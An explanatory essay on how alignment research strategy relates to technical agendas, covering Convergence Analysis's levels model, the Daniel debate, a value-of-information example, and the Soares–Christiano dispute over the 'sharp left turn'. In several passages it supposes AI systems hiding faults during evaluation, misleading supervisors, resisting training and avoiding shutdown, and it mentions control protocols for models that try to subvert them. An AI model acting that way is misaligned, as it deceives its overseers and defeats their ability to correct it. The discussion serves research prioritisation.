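# How alignment research strategy relates to technical progress and research prioritisation

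## What are strategy, agendas and technical progress in alignment research?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including when the systems are more capable than the people who oversee them. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, which also includes company procedures, technical standards and law. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, makes roughly this distinction and adds that alignment has to hold in the worst case, not just on average, such as when users try to subvert a system or when it meets situations unlike those in its training. People who work on alignment run experiments on existing models, prove theorems about idealised agents, build tools for inspecting neural networks and write arguments about what future systems will be like. They disagree, often sharply,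 about which of these activities is worth the time.

Much of the disagreement stems from the difficulty of getting evidence. Engineers can load a sample beam until it breaks, but alignment researchers, as Navaie points out, cannot ethically "test to failure" where the failure might be a catastrophe, and a capable system might hide its faults during an evaluation. In addition, when researchers wrote most of the field's agendas, the systems in question did not exist. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), a paper largely from the AI company Anthropic, addresses this last problem. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, and in 2022 no system broadly did. The paper therefore proposes choosing tasks at which human specialists succeed while ordinary people and the current model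 each fail alone. The ordinary people stand in for the outmatched overseer, and researchers use the specialists' answers to judge how well they did. In a first trial, on two question-answering tests, participants who chatted with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did unaided.

Some of the conditions that experiment had to imitate now exist. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026 AI systems passed documented expert baselines in graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, software-engineering benchmarks and structured medical-style diagnosis. Researchers can therefore ask a person to supervise a model that is better at the task. But these are bounded tasks with answers that somebody can check, and the advance is uneven. Alignment researchers worry most about work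 that nobody can check, done by a system with some reason to mislead, and the evidence about that case is still mostly indirect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists debate between capable systems among the methods of oversight and warns that such methods "might not scale to superhuman systems". *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, though companies do not document everything they do.

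### The levels of research

When direct tests are scarce, the choice of what to work on depends more on argument. In 2019 Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson sorted the research behind such choices into levels. All three were at Convergence Analysis, which studies how to reduce existential risks (roughly, risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster). They wrote for effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, but the classification fits alignment with little change.

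Values research, the most indirect level, is roughly ethics and produces a high-level goal. Strategy research is "high-level research on how to best achieve a high-level goal", and it produces a plan containing several strategic goals. Tactics research takes the plan as given and studies how to carry it out. If a strategic goal is to reduce competitive pressure around human-level AI, a tactical question might be how to foster trust between the American and Chinese governments. Implementation is the action itself. Rozendal and colleagues also describe informing research, which finds out what the world is like, and improvement research, which makes the other kinds better by refining methods, spotting neglected considerations or borrowing models from other fields. They warn that there is no sharp line between strategy and tactics and that one project can belong to several categories.

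In a follow-up post Convergence Analysis broke strategy research into four parts:

- mapping the space of possible actions and consequences
- constructing strategies, which means combining actions and putting them in order
- modelling what each combination would cause
- prioritising among the combinations

Tactics research has the same four parts at a more concrete grain, and the post expects people to jump back and forth between them.

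Suppose a group's values lead it to the goal "reduce the risk of losing control of AI". Its strategists consider slowing down development, limiting what AI systems may do unsupervised, changing how developers train them, and catching deceptive systems before release. Catching a deceptive system achieves little unless the company then holds it back, so they combine the two into one strategy. They consider whether a company under commercial pressure would stop a release, compare the strategy with the alternatives, and choose it. The tactical question is now how to detect deception. The group could question the model, watch it in staged situations, or use interpretability, which means reading what the model computes from its internal workings. It picks interpretability and narrows the question to whether a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as its input, can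 distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

The lowest level is a single experiment. A researcher takes a freely available model, instructs it to lie in some answers about geography, and trains the probe to distinguish those lies from sincere errors. She then tests the probe on answers about medicine. Her group would learn from informing research whether current models deceive anyone without such instructions. Improvement research would help with establishing that a model lied at all, which is an awkward part of the experiment's design.

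If the probe works on geography and fails on medicine, the first conclusion is tactical, namely that this probe is not good enough. If ten groups with better methods had the same experience, strategists would have to ask whether anyone should count on detection before release. Evidence can therefore inform strategy as well as tactics, though not automatically, since the group might just as reasonably blame the data. The experiment is also hard to classify, because it both carries out a strategy (Rozendal and colleagues allow that implementation can consist of doing more research) and informs the next one. Much of the disagreement about planning is over which of these roles matters more.

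### Plans, agendas, theories of change and results

A *plan* describes a sequence of steps from the present to a goal, such as safely deploying very capable AI. In the example, the plan would be to test each new model for deception and, if it fails, withhold it, change the training and test again.

A *research agenda* is a set of linked technical problems that a person or group works on for a stated reason. An influential early example was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits it with turning philosophical worries about advanced AI into a technical programme of five problems: negative side effects (damage done on the way to a goal), reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure stands for), scalable oversight, safe exploration (learning by trial and error without disastrous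 errors) and robustness to distributional shift (coping with conditions unlike those of training). Such a list is not yet a plan, because someone could solve all five problems and still not know who will apply the solutions, in what order, or whether they are enough.

A *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which someone expects a piece of research to reduce risk. It is easy to confuse with a *result*, which is what the research found. For example, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) found that strong language models trained on labels from weaker models consistently did better than those weaker models. This result holds whatever one believes about alignment. In one experiment on language tasks, GPT-4 was trained with a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and an extra training term that encouraged it to favor its own confident answers, and it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5.

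The theory of change also depends on an analogy in which the weak model represents humans and the strong model represents a future superhuman system. For the results to carry over, human errors must be similar enough to a weak model's errors, and the future system must not be trying to mislead its supervisors. A critic can accept all the paper's results and still reject the analogy. The paper itself is cautious here, and takes the shortfall that remained after plain training as a sign that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the widely used method of training models on people's ratings, may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

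"Technical progress" can mean more results, such as better tools, new proofs or higher scores. It can also mean that people are closer to building a very capable system they could justifiably trust. An agenda may produce results for years without bringing anyone closer to that, and two researchers who argue about whether alignment is "making progress" may mean different things by "progress".

### Who makes the choices

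An individual researcher chooses their next project and can change course within weeks, subject to their skills, their supervisors and the jobs available. An AI company decides which of its staff work on alignment and who may experiment on its most capable models, which in practice determines what many other people can study. A philanthropic funder is freer than the others to pay for several agendas that contradict one another, because it need not decide which is right. Government institutes choose with a public duty in mind. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has worked with the research organisation Redwood Research on AI control, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* describes as protocols intended to work even when a model tries to subvert them.

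Advice that suits one of these decision-makers may be useless to another. A doctoral student who tried to answer the donor's question of what mix of agendas the whole field needs might never get to an experiment. Rozendal and colleagues address each group separately. They ask researchers to work out and publish how their projects fit the larger picture, research organisations to reward staff for doing so, and donors to fund new strategy groups.

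All of them also have to decide what counts as part of the field. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that this boundary affects research priorities and whose concerns are considered. The paper sets out a simple view on which AI safety includes any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. It then presents evidence that people in the AI safety community often speak and act as though the field were narrower.

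### Is alignment "pre-paradigmatic"?

Many alignment researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic, meaning that people in it do not yet agree on its basic concepts, problems and standards of success. The idea comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" to mean either all the methods and values that a scientific community shares or, more narrowly, one exemplary achievement that others imitate, as physicists imitated Newton's *Principia*.

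Alignment research arguably lacks a shared paradigm because its rival approaches cannot yet be tested against each other. In an established science, rival theories predict different outcomes, and experiments gradually discredit one of them. Approaches to alignment differ most over systems that nobody can yet examine. Views range from thinking that aligning present models is a small version of the same problem to thinking that success with them reveals almost nothing about much more capable ones. An experiment that impresses people at one end of this range therefore seems irrelevant to those at the other. Researchers also use different methods, some relying on proofs and others on experiments, and their criticism often goes no further than calling the other side's method strange. Some have deliberately tried to build a shared framework. In *Paradigm-Building for AGI Safety Research*, Berg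 (2022) started from the principles of effective altruism, formalised the problem that safety research should solve, and set out the questions the field would have to answer to solve it.

Navaie offers a little evidence about standards. In a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. One person did all the coding, and the sample is so small that the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent. The finding is also weak support for the label, because Navaie finds independent verification limited in mainstream AI research too, and that field has many shared benchmarks.

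One objection to the label "pre-paradigmatic", from outside effective altruism, is that it circulates almost entirely on a few connected web forums (LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum) and in courses and agendas from the same circles. On this account, other researchers already have paradigms, and they choose one and design mechanisms with it. A further objection is that if funders announce that they want pre-paradigmatic research, the people they pay have a reason never to settle on a paradigm, and anyone who considers all existing frameworks flawed has an excuse not to read them.

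AI safety researchers and the wider AI field form separate communities. *Safetywashing* (2024) observes that scalable oversight had become popular among effective altruist researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic but had drawn little interest from the wider AI field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, two-thirds of them academics. Most were unfamiliar with scalable oversight and with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have the same reasons to gather resources and avoid shutdown. The safety researchers in the sample, about ten people, knew rather less than the others about standard machine-learning concepts.

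The strongest support for the objection comes from *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025). They reviewed 383 papers, mainly peer-reviewed, and found four clusters of terms: human and social concerns, safe reinforcement learning, supervised learning, and adversarial attacks. They see these as a natural extension of established disciplines such as control theory, reliability engineering and cybersecurity. However, their search ended in November 2023 and, as they acknowledge, left out the forums where the people who use the label publish. The largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers in data. Researchers in that area share methods and standards, but most are not working on AI more capable than its overseers. The objection therefore looks right about AI safety in the broad sense, and about where the word is used. Alignment in the narrower sense still lacks an agreed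 test, whatever it is called.

Those who accept the label disagree about how the field can reach a paradigm. Some want researchers to state their assumptions and explain their frameworks to one another until a common picture forms. Others reply that in Kuhn's account a paradigm wins by solving problems that supporters of rival paradigms already regard as acute, so researchers should try to solve one. The same division, over whether strategy must come first or comes out of the work, appears in advice about choosing a project. Rozendal and colleagues thought in 2019 that strategy research deserved priority. In a footnote they quote a different view from Allan Dafoe, then director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who considered the core problems too uncertain for a newcomer to hunt for the most valuable one and recommended getting "a feel for the research landscape" instead.

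## Why might a strategy be needed before choosing a problem?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives one argument for putting strategy first. In the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), his book about machines that far surpass human intellect, he argues that a discovery is worth only what the world gains by having it earlier. A mathematician who proves a famous theorem has done little good if somebody else would soon have proved it and nobody needed it in the meantime. Bostrom therefore wants people to pick problems that humanity has to solve before superintelligence arrives. He also wants them to favour problems where a little extra effort makes a real difference and where a solution would help in a wide range of possible futures.

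It is hard to know whether a problem meets the last condition. Bostrom thinks that for many of the quantities that matter, we are "radically uncertain even about their sign", meaning that we do not know whether more would be good or bad. He points out that international collaboration on AI, which sounds plainly good, might speed up progress towards superintelligence and so make the world less safe. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he finds that the short-term effects of openness about code and research are mostly beneficial, but that the later effects are much harder to judge, partly because the answer may depend on whether the aim is to benefit people now alive or future generations.

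Misjudging the size of a benefit wastes some effort, but people who mistake a harm for a benefit do more damage the harder they work. This is why Bostrom thinks analysis is most valuable when we don't know whether an action would help or harm. He wants analysts to look for "crucial considerations", arguments that could change which outcomes people should aim for and not just how to bring them about, and he warns that missing a single one could make well-meant efforts harmful. His other main recommendation is to build up a base of donors and researchers who can move resources when priorities become clearer. He places technical safety work after these, as one of several more specific objectives, and warns that some of it would also help people build more powerful AI.

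Some readers questioned the preference for projects that look good in every scenario. In the comments on *Superintelligence 29*, the last session of an online reading group on the book, one participant said it sounded like ambiguity aversion, the habit of avoiding unknown odds even when the average payoff is just as good. The participant conceded that the preference would make sense if people tend to overrate the benefits of their own projects and underrate the harms. That seems likely enough, but Bostrom does not argue for it.

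He is also confident that strategic insight itself does more good than harm, but not everyone agrees. A commenter on the 2019 post by Rozendal and colleagues thought that public strategy research probably does net harm, because good work reveals dangerous information and bad work confuses people. Rozendal and colleagues list both dangers themselves but still expect strategy research to do less harm than action.

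### The S-curve model

Rozendal and colleagues argue that nobody acts without some model of how the world works. Researchers who skip strategy still have one, but it stays implicit. Their example is "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that", which may never have been recognised as an assumption. They say such models are often wrong in a new field because people have given them little thought and have had no feedback on them.

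Acting on a wrong model can do damage that is hard to undo. For example, approaching the wrong policymakers, or the right ones badly, may for years make governments less willing to take existential risk seriously. Strategy research gives vaguer advice and is further from action, so people have more chances to catch a mistake. Rozendal and colleagues accept that acting teaches things that study cannot, but they think the risk of harm lowers the net value of learning that way.

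Ideally, study would continue until strategists reach "strategic clarity", meaning that they have finished mapping, combining and ranking the possible actions and know that they have missed no important consideration. In 2019, people working on existential risk were judged to have only a basic grasp of any of this.

They propose a model of when a field should move on. In this model, the total value of research at each level (values, strategy, tactics) follows an S-curve. It rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The marginal value, the value one more year of work adds, is the slope of that curve, so it is low at first, high in the middle and low again at the end.

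Two things hold strategy research back at the start. People who are unsure of their values, the level above strategy, are likely to work on strategic questions that turn out not to matter to them. The problems are also vague and tangled, which more work on values will not fix. Separating the questions and clarifying the concepts is slow, but once that is done, each successful piece of research raises several new questions and progress speeds up. Eventually the big questions are either solved or look intractable. The remaining questions are conceptually hard, depend on information nobody has yet, or belong to the level below strategy, where an extra year of work is now worth more.

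The resulting rule is to "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". In 2019 they thought that level was strategy, so they gave it priority. The rule is about where to put additional effort, so specialists at other levels may be best left where they are. Some tactical research is also worth doing early because it may suit many strategies or clear up a strategic question.

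The model plausibly describes how fields mature, but it offers no way to measure where a field is on the curve. This is a serious gap because the curve is flat at both ends. If a field's strategists are producing little, they may have barely begun, or they may have already found what they are going to find.

### Has strategy research run out?

Max Daniel, another researcher in the effective altruism community, replied to the post with roughly the second reading, though he said his view was weakly held and mostly based on impressions. He was pessimistic about strategy research that does not draw on tactics or data, and he thought effective altruists had mostly exhausted it on existential risk. The remaining questions seemed to him either intractable or answerable only by people who knew a particular setting well, for instance from inside an organisation. These conditions are very close to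 those that mark the end of the S-curve, so Daniel could accept the model and still reject the conclusion.

Daniel based his view on the record of strategy research, which funders had supported for years, notably at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Bostrom directed. If another year of such work were worth much, he would have expected to be able to point to more specific valuable results from the previous five years. He did credit it with some insights, such as that existential risks of human origin are much greater than natural ones. He also believed that many more crucial considerations exist, but he doubted that anyone could find them reliably by thinking at a desk.

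He objected to the order of the levels as well. In his view insights should travel up as often as down, and he would have given much more prominence to the ways in which tactical work changes strategy. The projects he wanted were mostly concrete inquiries into what the world is like:

- more complete data on what goes into AI research and what comes out
- a list of AI capability milestones for forecasters to use
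- interviews with US officials about how they understand AI

The last of these is relevant to the claim about irreversible harm. People can learn a lot about policymaking without influencing it if they interview officials, study past cases or work in government for a while.

Rozendal conceded this point, replying that the post should have warned against *affecting* the environment, not against interacting with it. Kristoffersson agreed that the diagram of levels glossed over much of the interaction between them, and that strategy research without data or tactics behind it was not useful. But he thought valuable work could be done with fairly little data, and that deciding which data to gather was itself a strategic question. Rozendal added that this field might need more deliberate study than a company does, because companies find out from their profits whether a strategy works, while people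 trying to prevent extinction get no such signal.

Kristoffersson expected further research of this type to produce insights comparable to those on which the whole idea of reducing existential risk rests. Daniel expected it not to, and said that Convergence could prove him wrong by delivering valuable strategy research within the next few years. Kristoffersson accepted the challenge and hoped to meet it soon, but cautioned that foundational research may take time to produce results. Neither of them said what would count as valuable, so it is hard to judge whose prediction is right.

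### What came of the predictions

Daniel's prediction about new crucial considerations is better supported, at least for the first few years. Karnofsky (2022) wrote in *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* that, as far as he could tell, nobody had found a revolutionary one in over a decade, although the people who found the original ones were still looking. At the time, he helped run Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, and had reason to want more such considerations.

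But Karnofsky drew a different lesson from it. He advised creative people to spend less time looking for considerations nobody had thought of and more on hard questions that everybody already knew about, such as how difficult alignment will be. If there were good arguments that it is very hard, funders could pay for efforts to persuade governments and companies to coordinate. If there were good arguments that it is not, they could support whichever developers seemed likely to act wisely. Without an answer, they could do neither with much confidence. Karnofsky considered this lack of clarity the bottleneck, and he estimated that fewer than 20 people had full-time jobs working on such questions.

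That estimate weakens Daniel's argument from the track record, since a handful of people may produce little in five years even if the work is worthwhile. The small number may also be a sign of how hard the work is. Six months later, someone considering grants for this research commented that he had met many people who supported others trying it but few who had put in substantial effort themselves.

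Karnofsky's example of success was the "biological anchors" report, an attempt to forecast when AI will transform the world. He admitted that the report handled many things imperfectly or badly, but other researchers had written further reports on those parts. He also asked which experimental results would be most informative about the difficulty of alignment. Such a question fits the two-way exchange Daniel wanted, because strategists need experimenters to answer it and experimenters need to know which results would matter.

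In a later post, Convergence Analysis collected "crucial questions for longtermists" (people who prioritise improving the long-term future) and broke them into sub-questions, including how hard AI safety is and whether work on it would speed up AI development. The S-curve model calls for this disentangling at the start, but the post leaves answering the questions to future work.

In February 2024, Convergence Analysis still saw no strategic clarity in AI governance, the study of how institutions should handle AI. Its *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* attributes this to the lack of reliable predictions from either AI expertise or forecasting methods, and recommends testing strategies against several possible futures. Five years on, AI governance would still be in the slow part of the S-curve.

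Convergence Analysis had nine staff and a budget of $950,000 in 2024. Its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* lists 20 articles, a conference on the economic effects of advanced AI, and a network of more than 30 researchers who study AI scenarios. One article sets out three "theories of victory", or accounts of what lasting safety would consist of: an international moratorium, oversight by a single powerful authority, and faster development of defensive technology. Researchers at the Centre for Future Generations took part in the network while writing their own scenarios, which is some outside evidence that people use the network.

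The most concrete influence Convergence Analysis claims is from its proposal for national registries of AI models. According to the review, it informed a proposed American rule on reporting by AI developers, and some of the proposal's language went into the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. This is the organisation's own account, written partly to attract donors, and even if accurate it does not clearly favour either side. A model registry is closer to tactics than to strategy, and the idea came from a survey of existing regulation, which is the sort of factual groundwork Daniel recommended. However, the survey was broad, and the researchers found the gap through it. Little of the list would help somebody choose between two technical agendas, because it is mostly about governance and economics.

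### A worked example

Decision theorists define the value of information as the expected result of deciding well with the information, minus the expected result of deciding well without it. Bostrom notes that, by this definition, information has no value if it could never change a decision. He also warns that the definition rests on idealisations that often fail in practice.

Suppose a group has twelve researcher-years to spend on agenda A or agenda B. Only one is right, and each is equally likely to be. A year on the right agenda yields one unit of progress, and a year on the wrong one yields nothing. If the group picks one at random, it can expect 12 × 0.5 = 6 units.

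Now suppose the group first spends two years on a desk study that identifies the right agenda 80 per cent of the time. Ten years remain, so the expected yield is 10 × 0.8 = 8, compared with 6 if the group tosses a coin and starts work immediately. The study would break even at an accuracy of 60 per cent, since 10 × 0.6 = 6, and below that the coin toss would be better.

The group could also spend the two years trying out agenda A. Suppose this pilot is just as informative as the desk study, so the group again chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time. The last ten years still yield 8 units, and the pilot has an even chance of producing one unit a year, which adds 2 × 0.5 = 1, for a total of 9. To match this with a desk study, the group would have to choose correctly 90 per cent of the time.

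So far the example favours Daniel, but it assumes that work on the wrong agenda is merely useless. Suppose instead that each year of that work does one unit of harm, perhaps by making AI more powerful without making it safer.

| First step | Wrong agenda yields nothing | Wrong agenda does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Choose blind | 6 | 0 |
| Two-year desk study | 8 | 6 |
| Two-year pilot of A | 9 | 6 |

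The desk study now gains the group six units over a blind choice, up from two. This illustrates Bostrom's point about unknown signs. The pilot loses its advantage because it is as likely to do harm as good during those two years. If a wrong year did more harm than a right year did good, the desk study would be the better choice.

Rozendal and colleagues would therefore reject the assumption that a pilot is harmless. Daniel would reject the 80 per cent accuracy figure for the desk study. If most of the questions that a desk study can settle are already settled, its accuracy might be close to 50 per cent, and the two years would be wasted.

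Daniel seems to have the stronger argument for much technical alignment research. A small experiment on an existing model is more like interviewing an official than lobbying one, so it falls under Rozendal's concession. The case for thinking first is much stronger for work that might make AI more capable, because it is unclear whether such work would do more good than harm.

Another weakness of the pilot is that the group has to be willing to abandon A. Bostrom imagines a project that has spent years and millions on a design when a new argument suggests that a different approach would be safer, and he doubts that most projects would give up what they had built. In the example where the wrong agenda is harmless, if the group switches only half the time when the pilot points to B, its expected total falls from 9 to 7.5. The desk study yields more than that, provided that people who have not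 yet started on either agenda follow the evidence.

Assuming even odds also makes both kinds of inquiry look more useful than they would be if the group already favoured one agenda. If the group were already 80 per cent sure of A, it could expect 9.6 units from starting at once. A desk study as accurate as before would not help it choose better. If the study pointed to A, the group would do what it had already planned, and if it pointed to B, the two agendas would look equally good. After spending two years on the study, the group could expect only 8 units.

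Rozendal and colleagues accept that the sooner human-level AI might arrive, the stronger the case for acting on current best guesses, but in 2019 they were too unsure of the date to act as if it were near. With only four researcher-years available and even odds, a blind choice yields 2 useful researcher-years on average. A perfect desk study would also yield 2, because it would leave only two researcher-years for the work, but a pilot with 80 per cent accuracy would yield 2.6.

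## Does most alignment research avoid the hard part of the problem?

The example of agendas A and B assumed that one of them was right. In 2022 Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment theory, argued that most existing agendas would leave the central problem unsolved even if they succeeded.

Soares is pessimistic about alignment because hardly anyone seems to be trying to solve it. People often assume that he is pessimistic because he finds the problem extraordinarily difficult, which he lists among his least favourite misconceptions of his views. He regards alignment as a normal scientific problem of the sort humanity has solved before. The main complication, in his view, is that people will probably have to master general intelligence before they have had much time to work with it.

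### The sharp left turn

Soares expects that a team will eventually build an AI whose capabilities suddenly generalise to situations far outside its training. Its alignment would not generalise with them, and its good behaviour would turn out to be shallow. He calls this the *sharp left turn*. Such an AI could master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world more or less alone, probably without specific training in its most impressive feats.

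His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left many descendants, which produced hunger and a liking for sex. When their descendants became clever enough to reason about reproduction, they kept eating and having sex for enjoyment rather than to spread their genes, and they invented condoms.

Soares thinks training pulls abilities in one direction much more strongly than it pulls goals. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, because a plan built on false beliefs tends to fail whatever its purpose. Nothing comparable pulls a system towards the goals its developers wanted, since good reasoning serves almost any goal. A system that reasons well also has a motive to resist some of its training, and it has a reason to avoid being switched off if that would make it achieve less.

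He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains its AI in games to follow English instructions, to let certain characters remove it from play, and to avoid strip-mining in Minecraft. The AI also learns to answer moral questions correctly, and the staff conclude that alignment was easy. After the sharp left turn, what the AI learned about forming accurate beliefs still works in new situations, but what it learned about accepting shutdown does not.

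Some people reply that a larger organisation, such as a government, would already have a slightly weaker AI and could keep the new one in check. Soares answers that humans broke away from the rest of the ecosystem and now build machines that fly faster and higher than any animal and carry more. He knows the usual responses, such as that natural selection was not a very intelligent process or that culture was a one-off invention, but he does not argue further. He says himself that he is asserting the sharp left turn here more than defending it.

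The analogy is also open to question. One commenter pointed out that evolution shaped people's goals only indirectly, by shaping how they learn and what they find rewarding. Each person's goals then developed from their own experience. The commenter therefore thought that a person's learning over a lifetime was a better model for AI training than evolution. That comparison is somewhat more encouraging, because people often come to value what their upbringing rewarded, although parents who reward honesty do not reliably raise honest adults.

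### Two proposals put to the test

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, Soares asks whether each proposal he knew of would still work after a sharp left turn. He presents most of them as short dialogues with imagined versions of their supporters.

One proposal is to train AI systems to be truthful, so that people could ask them whether they are plotting anything. Soares agrees that this would be useful but asks how developers would make truthfulness last. He thinks nobody knows how to keep a highly capable AI aimed even at a simpler goal, such as turning as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is just carbon atoms in a particular lattice, whereas truthfulness depends on what the listener believes and on which omissions or translations count as misleading. The proposal would help with the hard part only if truthfulness were more likely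 than other goals to survive a sharp rise in the AI's capabilities, and Soares had seen no argument that it is.

The other proposal, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which the researcher Paul Christiano founded. It involves training a second system to report the knowledge contained in the first. As Soares understands it, developers would use these reports to catch bad intentions early and train them away.

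He first questions whether training could still correct the AI. Developers train neural networks mostly by gradient descent, which makes small adjustments that each reduce the network's error. Humans owe most of their modern abilities to culture and textbooks, not to recent changes in their genes. If an AI similarly gained its new abilities from something other than gradient descent, developers might not be able to use gradient descent to correct it quickly.

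Soares also doubts that the second system could keep up. He imagines someone scanning the brains of mammals throughout evolution and getting quite good at decoding what the animals see, until one species invents language and abstract mathematics and the scanning tools become inadequate. If the second system did keep up, it would have to be very capable itself, and developers would need a reason to trust its reports after its own sharp left turn, which is again the problem of making an AI truthful.

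In a note, Soares sorts the approaches he has discussed:

| Relation to the hard part | Approaches | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a piece of it | about 3 | theoretical work that MIRI supports |
| Might help if they succeed far beyond his expectations | 1 or 2 | finding a common format for concepts; very ambitious interpretability |
| Mostly do not help, but may add a little safety | about 2 | extending an AI's concepts to new situations; current interpretability |
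| Assume it away or try to go around it | 9 or more | truthful AI; ELK; dividing work among narrow AI systems; agreements between AI developers |

The last row combines two different kinds of research. A supporter of narrow AI systems might accept everything Soares says about the sharp left turn and hope to make the world safe before anyone builds a system capable of it. If that worked, it would be as good as solving the problem. Soares is glad that some people are trying such approaches, though he doubts that any he has seen will work. He complains that the field consists almost entirely of contingency plans, with very little effort going into a Plan A.

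He does not ask researchers to share his opinion of which attempts are promising. For example, he expects Wentworth's search for a common format for concepts to fail, but welcomes it because success would solve a large part of the problem. If two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent agendas of this kind, he would start to like the odds. If each agenda had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, four agendas would give about an 8 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, and a hundred would give about 87 per cent. The chance with a hundred agendas would be much lower if many of them depended on the same mistaken assumption.

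### Did Soares describe the research fairly?

One commenter said they would have been embarrassed to publish criticism of imaginary paraphrases instead of quoting what the researchers had written. Soares had warned that he was probably misrepresenting people, and said that checking the dialogues with them had delayed publication too much. He used real quotations in one section, at the request of the researchers concerned.

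Some of the paraphrases were wrong. Wentworth replied that he had never spent much time on the project Soares described as his main focus. Someone who worked on ELK said that the team did not rely on asking an AI whether it was deceiving people, since the AI might not know. The same person thought ELK addressed a different part of the problem, because it was meant to help people judge an AI's actions correctly, while the sharp left turn was mostly about whether the AI would adopt the goals its training rewarded.

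The people behind truthful AI, however, largely agreed that it avoided the hard part. A co-author of the paper that proposed it told Soares that it had never been an attempt to solve that part. The hope was that standards of truthfulness would leave society better placed to deal with alignment later, and that the topic would attract talented people who were not otherwise thinking about it.

The same co-author said they did not work on the hard part directly because they could not yet see it clearly and feared that a premature attempt would produce work they would later consider irrelevant. They preferred to study several related questions and return to the central one occasionally, an approach they likened to the "rising sea" of the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who would develop the surrounding theory until a hard problem could be solved. This is a reasonable policy for one person,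 but if everybody followed it, nobody would be working on the hard part. The co-author agreed that more people should work on it.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano disagreed with Soares about method. He recommended working on the hardest difficulties that people can already describe concretely, while accepting that others will turn up. He also advised against becoming too pessimistic about a research direction until somebody can show fairly concretely where it gets stuck. He thought Soares relied on an intuition about the hard part that experiments and formal reasoning had not yet tested much, and that this intuition was probably too imprecise to guide the choice of research.

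ARC's team would propose an algorithm and then look for a case that broke it. Suppose the algorithm trains ELK's second system on questions that people can check. The system might learn to give whatever answer a human checker would believe. It would then answer correctly throughout training but wrongly exactly where the AI has information that people cannot see. When the team found such a case, it would look for a new technique that handles it or a general reason why no technique can.

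The team also asked whether a proposal would keep working as an AI's abilities extended beyond its training. They considered an AI whose model of cause and effect stays accurate in new settings, one that reasons correctly through longer chains of logic, and one that keeps learning by trial and error after its release. Christiano therefore did address generalisation, but he wanted to examine it one mechanism at a time.

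He took the same approach to Soares's point about abilities that do not come from gradient descent, and gave four examples:

- an AI might search through possible plans or hypotheses internally
- patterns of thought that gain influence inside the AI might crowd out others
- it might work out how to think better
- it might build new algorithms with alignment problems of their own

He thought some of these were real problems but did not think any of them ruined the approach. For instance, he thought an internal search was much like the search that gradient descent performs, so similar methods might align it. But developers cannot apply those methods to it directly. They would need training to produce an aligned search, and would have to show that an aligned search is nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one.

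For the last two examples, Christiano mainly hoped that an AI that was aligned so far would try to stay aligned. It would treat a risky new way of thinking as a problem to solve, as its developers would, though he accepted that it might fail. Soares would presumably object earlier in the argument, because he expects alignment before the turn to be only a set of trained habits, which would give the AI no particular wish to preserve its developers' goals while it improved itself. They therefore disagree about both how deep alignment goes before the turn and what happens during it.

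Christiano thought Soares's objection, that the second system would fall behind, was too vague to use. ARC wanted a system that stayed up to date after each small step of training, and Christiano asked what computation an AI could be running that would make this impossible. Without an answer, he took Soares to be saying little more than that ELK might be unsolvable.

### The dispute about concreteness

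Wentworth objected that Christiano had assumed the problem was already easy to state. If the hard part is stating it accurately and concretely, people who work only on difficulties they can already state will make very slow progress on it, or none.

He also thought researchers could learn from a pattern before they could describe it precisely. Once similar obstacles have come up in several strategies, he would try to work out what they have in common and mostly ignore strategies that do not address it. He compared waiting for a precise account to saying that nobody has any idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a full clinical trial is complete. He thought Christiano's policy would probably favour strategies whose flaws nobody had thought of yet.

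Christiano replied that he wanted people to give examples of a difficulty, show how it defeats particular proposals, and change their minds if it does not appear where they predicted. A difficulty could be "concrete" in this sense without being formal. He agreed with Wentworth about learning from repeated failures and said that ARC did much the same. But he argued that the sharp left turn did not come from such a pattern, because the existing strategies all failed for more basic reasons. He knew of none that overcame every concrete difficulty and then failed for the reason Soares gave.

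Wentworth called this a good reply and basically accepted it. Another participant suggested that each side was asking the other for concreteness, since Christiano wanted concrete problems from Soares and Soares wanted concrete solutions from Christiano. They also warned that someone following Wentworth's advice could spend unlimited time trying to state a problem that does not exist. Christiano did not accept the symmetry, because his team was writing down specific algorithms as well as specific problems. He thought the disagreement was about what kind of concreteness is possible or desirable in this field.

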